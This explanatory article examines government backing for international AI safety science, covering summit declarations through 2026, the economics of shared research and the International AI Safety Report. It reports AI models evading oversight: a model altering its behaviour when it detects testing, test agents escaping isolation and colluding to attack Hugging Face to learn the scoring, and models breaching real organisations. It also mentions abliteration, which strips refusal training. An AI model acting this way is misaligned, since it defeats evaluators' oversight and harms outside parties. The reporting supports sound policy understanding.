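# Political backing for the international science of AI safety, and what joint scientific action would require

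## What the international science of AI safety is, and how to judge its political backing

The international science of AI safety is research, testing and expert review that people in several countries do together to learn how advanced AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. It includes scientific assessments, in which appointed experts tell governments what existing research shows, joint tests of AI models by national institutes, and meetings between scientists from rival states. Some researchers also want shared laboratories. Heads of government have endorsed this kind of work at summits since 2023, but endorsement requires little of them, and these efforts differ widely in the authority, funding and access to AI systems that governments have given them.

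### Models, tests and institutes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text, produce software or interpret images, and people can adapt it to many other tasks. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) describes the frontier as the few most powerful systems, which developers train on billion-dollar supercomputers and whose capabilities are the most hazardous and hardest to predict.

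Other developers catch up quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Governments therefore get roughly that much warning before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. If testers find one in a company's closed model this spring, it may be in freely available files by next spring, and nobody can recall those files.

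AI safety research is the study of how to measure, prevent and limit serious harm from AI systems, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. One team might study how to keep a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon, while another studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, which is called interpretability. What counts as AI safety is partly a political matter. Chatham House, in *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), observed that governments share no definition of AI safety and that national definitions follow political priorities. China, for instance, defines the risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security.

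An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well safeguards restrain it. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that testers use to compare models. Others are closer to experiments. In an uplift study, for example, researchers measure how much more a would-be attacker can do with a model than without it. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but Bengio and colleagues warn that it cannot reliably show the absence of one, since the ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. Some newer models also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Casper and colleagues cite Claude 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic. It commented on being tested so often that outside testers at Apollo Research concluded that their evaluations could not give reliable evidence of its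 alignment, meaning whether it actually pursues the goals its makers intend.

Pre-release access is permission for outside testers to examine a model before the public can use it. With the most limited access, testers send the model questions and read the answers, as a customer would. Deeper access lets them inspect the model's internal workings ("white-box" access) or train it further to see which abilities emerge (fine-tuning access). Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require both of these deeper kinds for external auditors, on site and from the start of a model's development. Without such a requirement, the developer decides who gets access and how much.

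An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and researches its risks. The United Kingdom founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The US Commerce Department runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. Japan and South Korea also have institutes.

### Why do this research across borders

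Ho, Barnhart and colleagues point out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that people can use AI products across borders and that misuse or an accident in one state can hurt another, so a government that regulates only at home may fail to manage the risks even within its own territory. These risks became more concrete in 2026, when AI models escaped from poorly isolated test environments and compromised outside systems. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), in which the news agency Report relayed a Reuters story.

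Doing this science jointly can also save effort. Once a laboratory in one country has worked out how to stop a model from assisting with a pathogen, other countries can use the method without depriving the first of it. If ten national institutes each spend a year building the same test of hacking skills, they spend ten years of work on one test. Few people could build such tests. Ho and colleagues called safety talent "very scarce" in 2023, and *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted 489 full-time equivalents at 45 organisations in the non-technical half of the field, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. Some repetition is useful because a second team can catch the first team's errors, but it is more useful when the two teams have planned it.

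The last part of the case is that governments that disagree about the facts have little on which to base common rules. Ho and colleagues add that some risks may call for international action before they materialise, and that states find it hard to prepare without a widely accepted picture of where AI is heading. They take as models the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the scientific panel that studies ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol. Shared facts make common rules possible but do not oblige states to adopt them. Governments have had regular scientific assessments of climate change for decades, and fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy.

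### The public-good problem in numbers

States often do not pay for joint research, even when it is a bargain. Economists' standard explanation relies on the idea of a public good, which is something that one party can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can stop others from using. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue that much of the knowledge from safety research fits this description, and that states and companies will therefore tend to underinvest in it.

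Suppose a safety research programme costs 10 and returns 7 to each of two states, A and B, whichever of them pays for it.

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | A gains 4, B gains 4 | A loses 3, B gains 7 |
| **A does not pay** | A gains 7, B loses 3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

When both pay, there are two programmes, so each state receives 14, spends 10 and comes out 4 ahead. When A pays alone, it spends 10 to receive 7 and loses 3, while B gets 7 for nothing. A therefore does better by not paying, whatever B does, because it gets 7 instead of 4 if B pays and 0 instead of a loss of 3 if B doesn't. The same reasoning applies to B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither state pays and both get 0, although each would gain 4 if both paid.

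If a programme costs *c* and gives each of *n* states a benefit of *b*, a lone state has no reason to pay for it when *b* < *c*, but the group gains whenever *nb* > *c*. In the example with two states, the programme costs 10 and benefits each state by 7, for a total of 14. With twenty states the total benefit would be 140, but still no state would fund the programme alone out of self-interest.

The outcome depends on the figures. If A has more at stake and a programme is worth 12 to it, A will pay alone and gain 2, and B will receive its 7 for free. Blomquist and colleagues call this a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson, and suggest that a great power might supply some safety in this way while mainly serving itself. The table also assumes that the two programmes discover different things. If both states fund the same study, each spends 10 and receives only 7, so both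 lose 3. If they split the cost of that study, each pays 5 and gains 2. If each funds a different study, both gain 4. A common research agenda is therefore useful even if neither state gives the other money.

A promise to pay only if the other side pays would also remove the temptation, provided that each government believes the promise, which is hard to arrange. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, lists political turnover as a difficulty alongside free-riding, because cooperation on safety takes years or decades and an election can bring in leaders who put competitiveness first and abandon what their predecessors negotiated.

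How many states need to take part depends on the kind of research. A method for proving mathematically that a system meets its specification would benefit everyone once any team found it, which is a reason to concentrate money on the strongest teams. Monitoring needs wide participation because unsafe development anywhere can endanger people everywhere. It protects people only about as well as the least capable country can carry it out, so a rich state may gain by paying for a poor one's capacity. Common standards for assessing models also need broad participation, because developers could otherwise move to wherever the rules are lightest. Blomquist and colleagues take these cases from the general literature on global public goods, where disease surveillance is the usual example of the weakest link.

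The framework has limits, several of which Blomquist and colleagues admit. Safety knowledge may be a public good, but producing it takes computing power and experts, which are scarce, and access to models, which a company or government can refuse to outsiders. The table therefore explains low funding better than it explains refusals of access. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that calling safety everybody's responsibility lets the leading developers and states off too lightly, and that poorer countries may see safety requirements as an obstacle to their own development.

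### How much safety research there is

For years, the available counts seemed to confirm that there was too little AI safety research. The best-known estimate, published in *Science* in May 2024 by Bengio and 24 co-authors, is that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. The paper called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Other figures from the period are similar. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives about 2% for the top machine-learning venues. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University also found 2%, for AI research overall, as reported in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, with data to the end of 2023, recorded fast growth from a very low base.

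Those numbers are now out of date, at least for the leading conferences. The newest count, in *Whose Safety?* (2026), shows safety research rising from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of those accepted at the venues studied, to 1,282 papers, or 6.4%, in 2025. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from the three largest machine-learning conferences from their titles and abstracts. It found that safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come.

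The figure depends heavily on what each count includes. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on addiction and the loss of skills as neglected AI risks, puts safety at about 12% of papers at top venues in 2025, up from 9% in 2022. Its 2022 figure is higher than the *Whose Safety?* figure for 2025. The older estimate of 1–3% covered AI publications generally, while the new counts cover selective conferences, so the old and new figures aren't directly comparable. All three recent counts do show the share rising.

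The number of safety papers can grow without giving governments the research they need. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the three-conference count, 657 are on interpretability and 457 on training methods for alignment. Only 55 are on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, 9 on the control of models that may not be trustworthy, and 3 on biological risk, all topics close to the questions a ministry would ask. The gap is probably narrower than it looks, because a great deal of safety work appears in preprints, technical reports and blog posts, according to the post that reports the count. Among philanthropic funders, the post found that Open Philanthropy, a private foundation, was credited in 120 of the papers and the next most credited funder in 10.

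The work already comes from many countries. ETO's *AI safety*, a page of its research almanac, lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation and 6,772 with at least one at a Chinese organisation. Germany, the United Kingdom and India each have between 2,300 and 2,600. Chinese output grew by 365% over the period and American output by 66%. Since the almanac counts only articles in English, it presumably understates the Chinese share.

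### Objections to joint research

Researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appear on at most a tenth of the conference papers, although counting company work that never reaches a conference would raise the proportion. Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, which comes to 232 if no paper is shared between them. Sceptics of public programmes can still argue, with some justification, that the companies already do this research and have better access to the models than any outsider will get.

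The economic reply is that companies have too little reason to fund the most exploratory research, because it has large upfront costs and its benefits spill over to competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of liability insurance for frontier AI, treats public grants as essential for this reason, but also suggests that compulsory insurance could push companies into funding research jointly.

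A scientific reply is that someone other than the developer should check the results. In the pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), none of ten alignment papers had independent verification. This is weak evidence, since the study covered only ten papers and used a single coder. The true rate could be as high as 27.8% on the study's interval, but even then most papers would be unchecked. Outside researchers also face legal obstacles. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), those who study AI systems in use will probably need protection from liability, or have to rely on partnerships between public bodies and companies.

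Part of the objection still holds despite these replies. Ho and colleagues, who outline their own international safety project, concede that it could struggle to obtain the models it needs and might draw good researchers away from the laboratories where they are most useful. A joint programme without access to frontier models would be a poor substitute for the companies' own work.

Another worry is that shared work may spread dangerous capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues take this seriously, since better interpretability can help an overseer spot a fault but can also help a developer build a stronger system. They list work that researchers can separate fairly cleanly from capabilities, such as testing protocols, incident-response plans and shutdown mechanisms, and work that they cannot, including much alignment research. Bucknall, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical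 AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, likewise conclude that the danger depends on the subject, and think that research on verification and shared protocols may suit even rivals. Casper and colleagues compare such subjects to aviation safety, on which Boeing and Airbus exchange information while competing for the same customers. The objection therefore applies more to particular projects than to cooperation as such, but those projects include some of the research that matters most.

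Scientific consensus takes time, and AI may develop too quickly for it. The IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues use for comparison had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers, and governments go through the key documents line by line. Ho and colleagues accept that AI may need lighter and less official panels. The Singapore agenda suggests that such panels can work quickly, since its contributors met on 18 and 19 May 2026 and the finished text is dated July. But they were agreeing on what to study, which is easier than agreeing on how large a risk is or what to do about it. Governments are also bound a little more by a text they have approved line by line than by one they have merely received.

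International discussion of AI safety remains political even when scientists lead it. Chatham House argued that exchanges led by scientists can calm the discussion, because scientists are more comfortable with uncertainty than ministers are. But it added that politicians can co-opt, reframe or blame supposedly independent experts, and that some scientists bring their own political leanings.

### Five tests of political backing

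Political backing means what governments actually give a scientific effort. Readers can judge it by mandate, money, access, membership and use. With these five tests, they can compare a UN panel with, say, a testing agreement between two institutes.

The strength of a mandate depends on who ordered the work and for how long. A body established by law or by a resolution of the UN General Assembly is harder to abolish than one that depends on a minister's invitation. The length of the mandate matters as much as its source. A panel with a term of several years can plan a second assessment before finishing the first, while one that must seek renewal after each summit can lose support whenever a government changes.

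The test of money covers both the amount and how secure it is. In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had one of $6.7 billion, according to *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the University of Oxford's press release for the *Science* paper. The comparison is loose, since the FDA regulates food and medicines for the whole country, but it shows roughly how large the gap is. A modest sum guaranteed for five years can do more for research than a larger one that the government may cancel within a year, because scientists rarely leave permanent posts for a project that may soon lose its funding.

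Access covers which models and data the scientists can examine, how deeply, and when. Testers who see a model before release can still influence whether and how the company releases it. It also matters who can withdraw permission. An institute that relies on the goodwill of a company or foreign government has weaker access than one with a legal right to it, even if both see the same model on the same day.

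The membership question that matters most is whether the United States and China take part. Researchers at organisations in these two countries write more of the safety literature than those in any other country, and developers in either country will give little weight to an agreed finding that their government rejects. It also matters whether a government joins officially or only lets its scientists attend in a personal capacity. Ho and colleagues expect small groups of frontier states to act faster on urgent risks and broad groups to build more durable agreement. A company or security service may also show three allies a model that it would not show to thirty governments.

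Use is the hardest of the five to establish. Scientists' findings are used when they change a decision, such as when a legislature rewrites a bill, a regulator sets a threshold, or a company delays a release or repairs a safeguard because of them. A favorable mention in a communiqué does not count. Even when a decision changes, it is hard to credit the change to one source, since the government might have acted anyway. Tracing influence is harder still because many scientific assessments deliberately follow the IPCC's rule of being relevant to policy without prescribing it, so they contain no recommendations to compare with later laws.

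## What heads of government have declared, from Bletchley Park in 2023 to November 2026

Heads of government have issued joint declarations on AI every year since 2023. The declarations are not legally binding, and several governments that signed one had dropped the subject by the next meeting. A few declarations still led to lasting scientific work, mostly where a government was willing to fund it.

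### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government held the first summit of the series at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a 2025 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the organisers' three aims. They wanted to strengthen the science of frontier risk, give companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks, and prepare governments to cooperate on risks that cross borders.

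Science benefited from the Bletchley summit, which led to the expert panel that writes the International AI Safety Report. Britain and the United States were also building institutes to test models. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Britain had announced £100 million earlier in 2023 for a taskforce that became AISI, and that the United States launched its own institute that November. The £100 million was a national decision, and the summit's signatories promised no money as a group.

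In the same year, the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency. It produced a set of principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The code asks developers to test whether their models pose biological threats or can copy themselves, and to invest in safety research. Kraus cites Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, who said that the G7 had "built heavily upon" promises that American developers had already made to Washington.

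Leaders met again in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the European Union signed the main declaration, but China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not. The Report's panel had an interim version ready, and a broader set of companies presented safety frameworks. The leaders also backed cooperation between national institutes. That autumn the United States announced the international network of institutes, whose members included Australia, France and the European Union.

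### Paris and Alberta in 2025

France hosted the next full summit in February 2025, renamed it the AI Action Summit and devoted much more of it to innovation and economic opportunity. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €200 billion fund for Europe. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, writes that the organisers moved discussion of the newly released Report to a back room, while outside groups used hotels around Paris to present their work on security threats. A second RUSI commentary, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, was more positive about those side events and described real progress over the year in research on managing AI risks.

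More than 60 signatories backed the summit's statement, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. Many observers attributed the American refusal to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion.

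Another reason may have been that the US government wanted no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations, as *The Times* reported during the summit, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh. In the French text of the statement, on the Gendarmerie nationale's website, the participants reaffirm their support for a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both under the UN. They also say the Bletchley and Seoul summits played a decisive part in cooperation on AI safety. The support for a panel was the Paris summit's most useful result for science, and the General Assembly created the UN Panel six months later.

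The British refusal is harder to interpret. The second RUSI commentary took the refusal and Britain's continued spending on AISI as signs that Britain might defend the Bletchley legacy. But soon after the summit, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which brought it closer to US priorities.

The G7 followed the same course that summer. Its leaders had still paid attention to risk in 2024, when they invited Pope Francis to their summit in Apulia and he called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In June 2025, in Alberta, they issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that, as Kraus points out, does not contain the word "safety". Their main worries were the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology. They left out AI-powered biological threats and deepfake fraud,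 and promised to speed up adoption, meet AI's energy demand and help small businesses.

Kraus attributes much of this to the change of government in Washington, since other leaders had an interest in not provoking President Donald Trump over a subject he disliked. But he does not think Trump explains everything, and his best evidence is France. In 2022 the French government proposed that the EU's AI Act should cover general-purpose models. About eighteen months later, a year before Trump's re-election, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former minister under Macron, was warning that the cost of compliance could put the company out of business. This does not prove that Mistral's lobbying changed French policy, but Trump's second term cannot have caused the change.

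### New Delhi and Evian in 2026

India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including the United States, which had not signed the one in Paris, and China. The declaration committed them to little, since its initiatives were voluntary. The French safety group CeSIA titled an issue of its newsletter from that time *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"), after the seven "chakras" into which the Indian organisers had grouped their themes.

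Macron brought the subject back to the G7 when France hosted its summit at Evian in June. He urged the members to work together on regulating advanced AI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for an "international forum" in which countries could draw up safeguards, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). A week before the summit, the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that Macron therefore also spent the summit looking for a way to give "trusted partners" access to such systems. Leaders discussing common safety rules could not be sure that their own experts would be allowed to use the models.

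### The summer's incidents and the White House accord

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the American evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests since April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during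 cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In one case, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had suggested in 2025 that a major security incident might make governments take the risks of AI more seriously. The American government responded on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). It is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. An outside auditor could still be an improvement on a company checking only itself, but auditing by private agreement in one country does little for scientists elsewhere unless someone shares the findings with them.

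### Why Washington objects to global rules

On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). He has also said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence", according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

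His administration had explained the objection in more detail in 2025. In its AI Action Plan, it complained that "too many" international efforts on AI governance had called for burdensome regulation. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that restricting AI would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations, and that he wanted international rules that help people to create AI. When the administration renamed the American institute CAISI, it also told the institute to guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments.

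Kraus finds several concerns behind this position. The administration sees foreign digital rules, above all the EU's, as a way to tax or hold back American companies. It believes it is in a race with China and could lose if it delays. Some Republicans also suspect that "AI safety" is a polite name for left-wing policy on race, gender and misinformation. Trump distrusts multilateral bodies and withdrew the United States from several in his first term.

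The worry about foreign rules has some basis, because most leading developers are American and any rule for frontier models would mainly affect them. The suspicion about social policy applies to the G7's code of conduct, which covers subjects such as misinformation and diversity, but a joint test of whether a model can escape its test environment involves neither. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2025 that governments should deal with security risks through a separate process limited to the most advanced models, since Washington would find this less threatening than broad regulation. He advised against steering the summits back to Bletchley's goals, because an agenda that mixed extreme risks with economic growth and social harms would produce weak results on all of them.

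### The scientists' letter of 13 October

The open letter from about 400 scientists came two weeks after the White House accord. According to Report, the signatories argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI.

Their first priority was containment. They wanted frontier models to start out air-gapped, meaning on machines with no connection to outside networks, and under independent oversight. They also wanted organisations that develop or test models with hacking skills to adopt strict containment standards at once, without waiting for governments to agree on a formal regime. The international body they proposed would set such standards for the whole industry and eventually make its registry of incidents public.

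These demands follow from what had gone wrong in the summer. In a properly air-gapped test, the agents would have had no network connection to Hugging Face. A registry would let a laboratory learn from an escape elsewhere before it ran a similar test. Air-gapping would make international science harder, though, because foreign institutes could not test an air-gapped model over the internet. Their staff would have to travel to the developer's site, with permission from the developer and probably from its government.

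European officials did not seem to be looking for a new body. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act may be sufficient for what companies offer in Europe, but it has less power over experiments inside an American laboratory, where a dangerous test could affect Europeans before the company had sold them anything.

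### The Paris Call of 9 November

Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video. That evening the Élysée published a joint text, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The *Paris Call* presents itself as a continuation of earlier work, including the Hiroshima process, the companies' commitments at Seoul, the G7 meeting at Evian and a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September.

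Governments published different lists of who had signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It also lists four civil-society groups, including LawZero, Bengio's research organisation. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but nine companies, without Japan's Sakana AI.

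The three extra states may have signed late, since the Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. But Dutch officials may instead have confused taking part with signing. Their list consists of France, the host, and the governments whose leaders took part, according to an Élysée communiqué reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Press reports on 10 November still gave six signatories, so the British signature in particular is uncertain.

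Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call. Macron wrote afterwards that he had secured commitments "from everyone", in the translation in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), but that cannot have included the US government.

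This was a partial test of Ó hÉigeartaigh's idea that Washington would accept a narrower agenda. The text concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, with nothing on diversity or the environment. That was enough to bring a senior American official to the meeting, but his government did not sign. The test was only partial because the signatories also call for a "regulatory framework" and oversight by national authorities, which the administration was always likely to dislike.

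For scientists, the most useful promises concern evaluation. The signatories agree to build a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared methods and technical standards. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and to set up a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and the results of stress tests. They recognise a role for the international network of national institutes in making results comparable. If they carry this out, a small country's experts could compare tests from several laboratories without repeating them all.

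Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to install mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise bears directly on the summer's break-ins, which happened during testing. The promise on access is weaker. Companies will support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outside testers in can continue as before, and one that offers very little access can argue that this is its existing practice.

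The wording is also cautious on open-weight models. Developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, but do not say what they will do about it. A shutdown mechanism also could not stop copies that others have already downloaded.

The October letter provides a useful measure of how far the signatories went.

| What the scientists asked for in October | What the signatories of the Paris Call agreed in November |
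|---|---|
| Models at first cut off from outside networks | Shutdown mechanisms, but no requirement to isolate models |
| Industry-wide containment standards | A common framework for evaluation and risk management, still to be written |
| Independent oversight | Oversight by national authorities, and independent evaluation where "appropriate" |
| An international body | To explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |
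| A registry of security incidents, eventually public | To share information on serious incidents; the public repository is for test results |

The published versions even differ on verification, meaning ways to check that others are keeping their word. The French and Dutch versions list it among the areas where participants saw an urgent need for results, while the same sentence in the Canadian version does not mention it. This could be a drafting error, but governments also find it hard to agree on verification.

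The French presidency called the text the first to bring together companies' commitments to an international response to the risks of the most advanced models. This somewhat overstates its novelty, since the signatories themselves cite the commitments that companies made at Seoul in 2024. Libnanews (2026) noted that the Élysée's communiqué contained no timetable or system of sanctions. CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce it. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, offered the expertise of her country's institute but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, which a common framework would have to allow.

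### Britain's offer and the G20

The next leaders' agreement may come from the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said that AI will be its main focus. He told the UN General Assembly in September that he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" and to draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. He repeated the plan on Macron's call in November and offered AISI's expertise. 10 Downing Street's account of the call, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), opens with his thanks to Macron for advancing international cooperation.

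Burnham hopes that leaders will approve an agreement at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, from the Greek news site Enikos, reports that Politico compared his plan with Gordon Brown's use of the G20 in 2009 to strengthen financial regulation after the banking crisis. An unnamed senior figure familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the approach would have to resemble a "coalition of the willing", the name for the group of states planning security guarantees for Ukraine. A second figure said success could be a triumph for middle powers. Politico was less confident, because the Ukraine coalition has worked for almost two years on arrangements that do not yet exist. Few people know what form Burnham's pact would take.

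Brown also had American support, which Burnham lacks. In 2009 the United States was in the middle of the crisis and wanted a coordinated response, whereas in 2026 its president has said in advance that he will resist. A coalition without the United States could still agree on test methods and pay for research, but it could not oblige American companies to open their models to foreign scientists.

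G20 leaders do not meet in Miami until later in December 2026, so the summit has not yet produced anything on AI safety. Trump will hand over the G20 presidency to Burnham there. Politico expected Burnham to avoid any substantial move at the summit and to begin private talks instead.

Meanwhile, King Charles III received AI executives at Buckingham Palace on 4 December to launch ten "Dumfries House Principles", published by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity. According to Freedom Bunker's *Little Time To Lose* (2026), the companies helped to draft the principles, but none has formally signed them, and there is no enforcement or reporting. In a passage relevant to Burnham's plan, the drafters argue that red lines on bioweapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement, the sort the G20 would have to negotiate.

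### Attention and resources

Political attention has returned to AI safety. In June 2025 the G7's leaders published a statement on AI that did not mention safety. Seventeen months later, at least six governments signed a text on loss of control. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and the UN Panel met in Barbados in November. The summer's break-ins only partly explain this, because Macron was already calling for joint regulation at Evian in June 2026, when European leaders' most immediate complaint was that they could not use American models.

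This kind of attention can disappear quickly, even without an election. Under Macron, France has proposed regulating general-purpose models, opposed regulating them, hosted a summit that pushed safety aside, and then led the Paris Call. Companies' promises can lapse as well. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, leading developers signed a pledge to limit AI's risks to elections. It expired at the end of that year, and Kraus found no effort at the next conference to replace it.

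There is also a strong case that declarations carry no resources. The signatories in Paris named no sum for joint testing and no host for the repository. Four days later, the EU's leaders met in Dublin for their first summit devoted to AI and heard from Hinton about its risks. The same day, von der Leyen put the investment needed for Europe's "technological sovereignty" at no less than €500 billion, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). That estimate covers what Europe must spend on an entire industry, so it isn't directly comparable to a research budget, but it suggests where European governments expect their next AI spending to go.

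The lack of money in the Paris Call's text is not decisive by itself. The Bletchley Declaration had no budget either, and it took a government that had already committed £100 million to follow it with actual tests. The network of institutes was formed some months after the Seoul summit. Less than a month has passed since the Paris Call, so it is too early to call it a failure. But Britain and Japan have so far offered the expertise of institutes they already fund, and no government has publicly offered to pay for or run the new repository.

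## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a scientific assessment of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people can manage them. It came out of a promise governments made at Bletchley Park in 2023, which has led to a publication every year since. More than 100 experts contribute to it, led by Yoshua Bengio. It makes no policy recommendations.

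### From the Bletchley mandate to a finished text

The governments at Bletchley agreed to build a shared understanding of frontier risks through an independent international report. As host, Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the report and placed its secretariat in AISI. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Britain will run the secretariat until governments agree on a "suitable long-term international home". Britain was still running it in February 2026. The second edition lists nine secretariat staff from AISI and five from Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.

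British ministers appoint the chair. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair makes the final decisions on the Report's scope, writers and wording.

Bengio begins by choosing the writers. The 2026 edition had more than 30, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Mila recruits and pays them under a contract with Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT explained in *International Resource* (2025), a procurement notice, that the writers had to be accountable to the chair, and that hiring them through his institute would link them to him directly.

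Outside specialists read early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to a group of senior scientists, to companies and civil-society organisations, and to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members come from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Under the 2024 rules, the panel meets at least twice for each edition. The writers consider the comments but don't have to accept them. If panel members cannot agree on a point, the chair decides and then shows them a near-final version. Members who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

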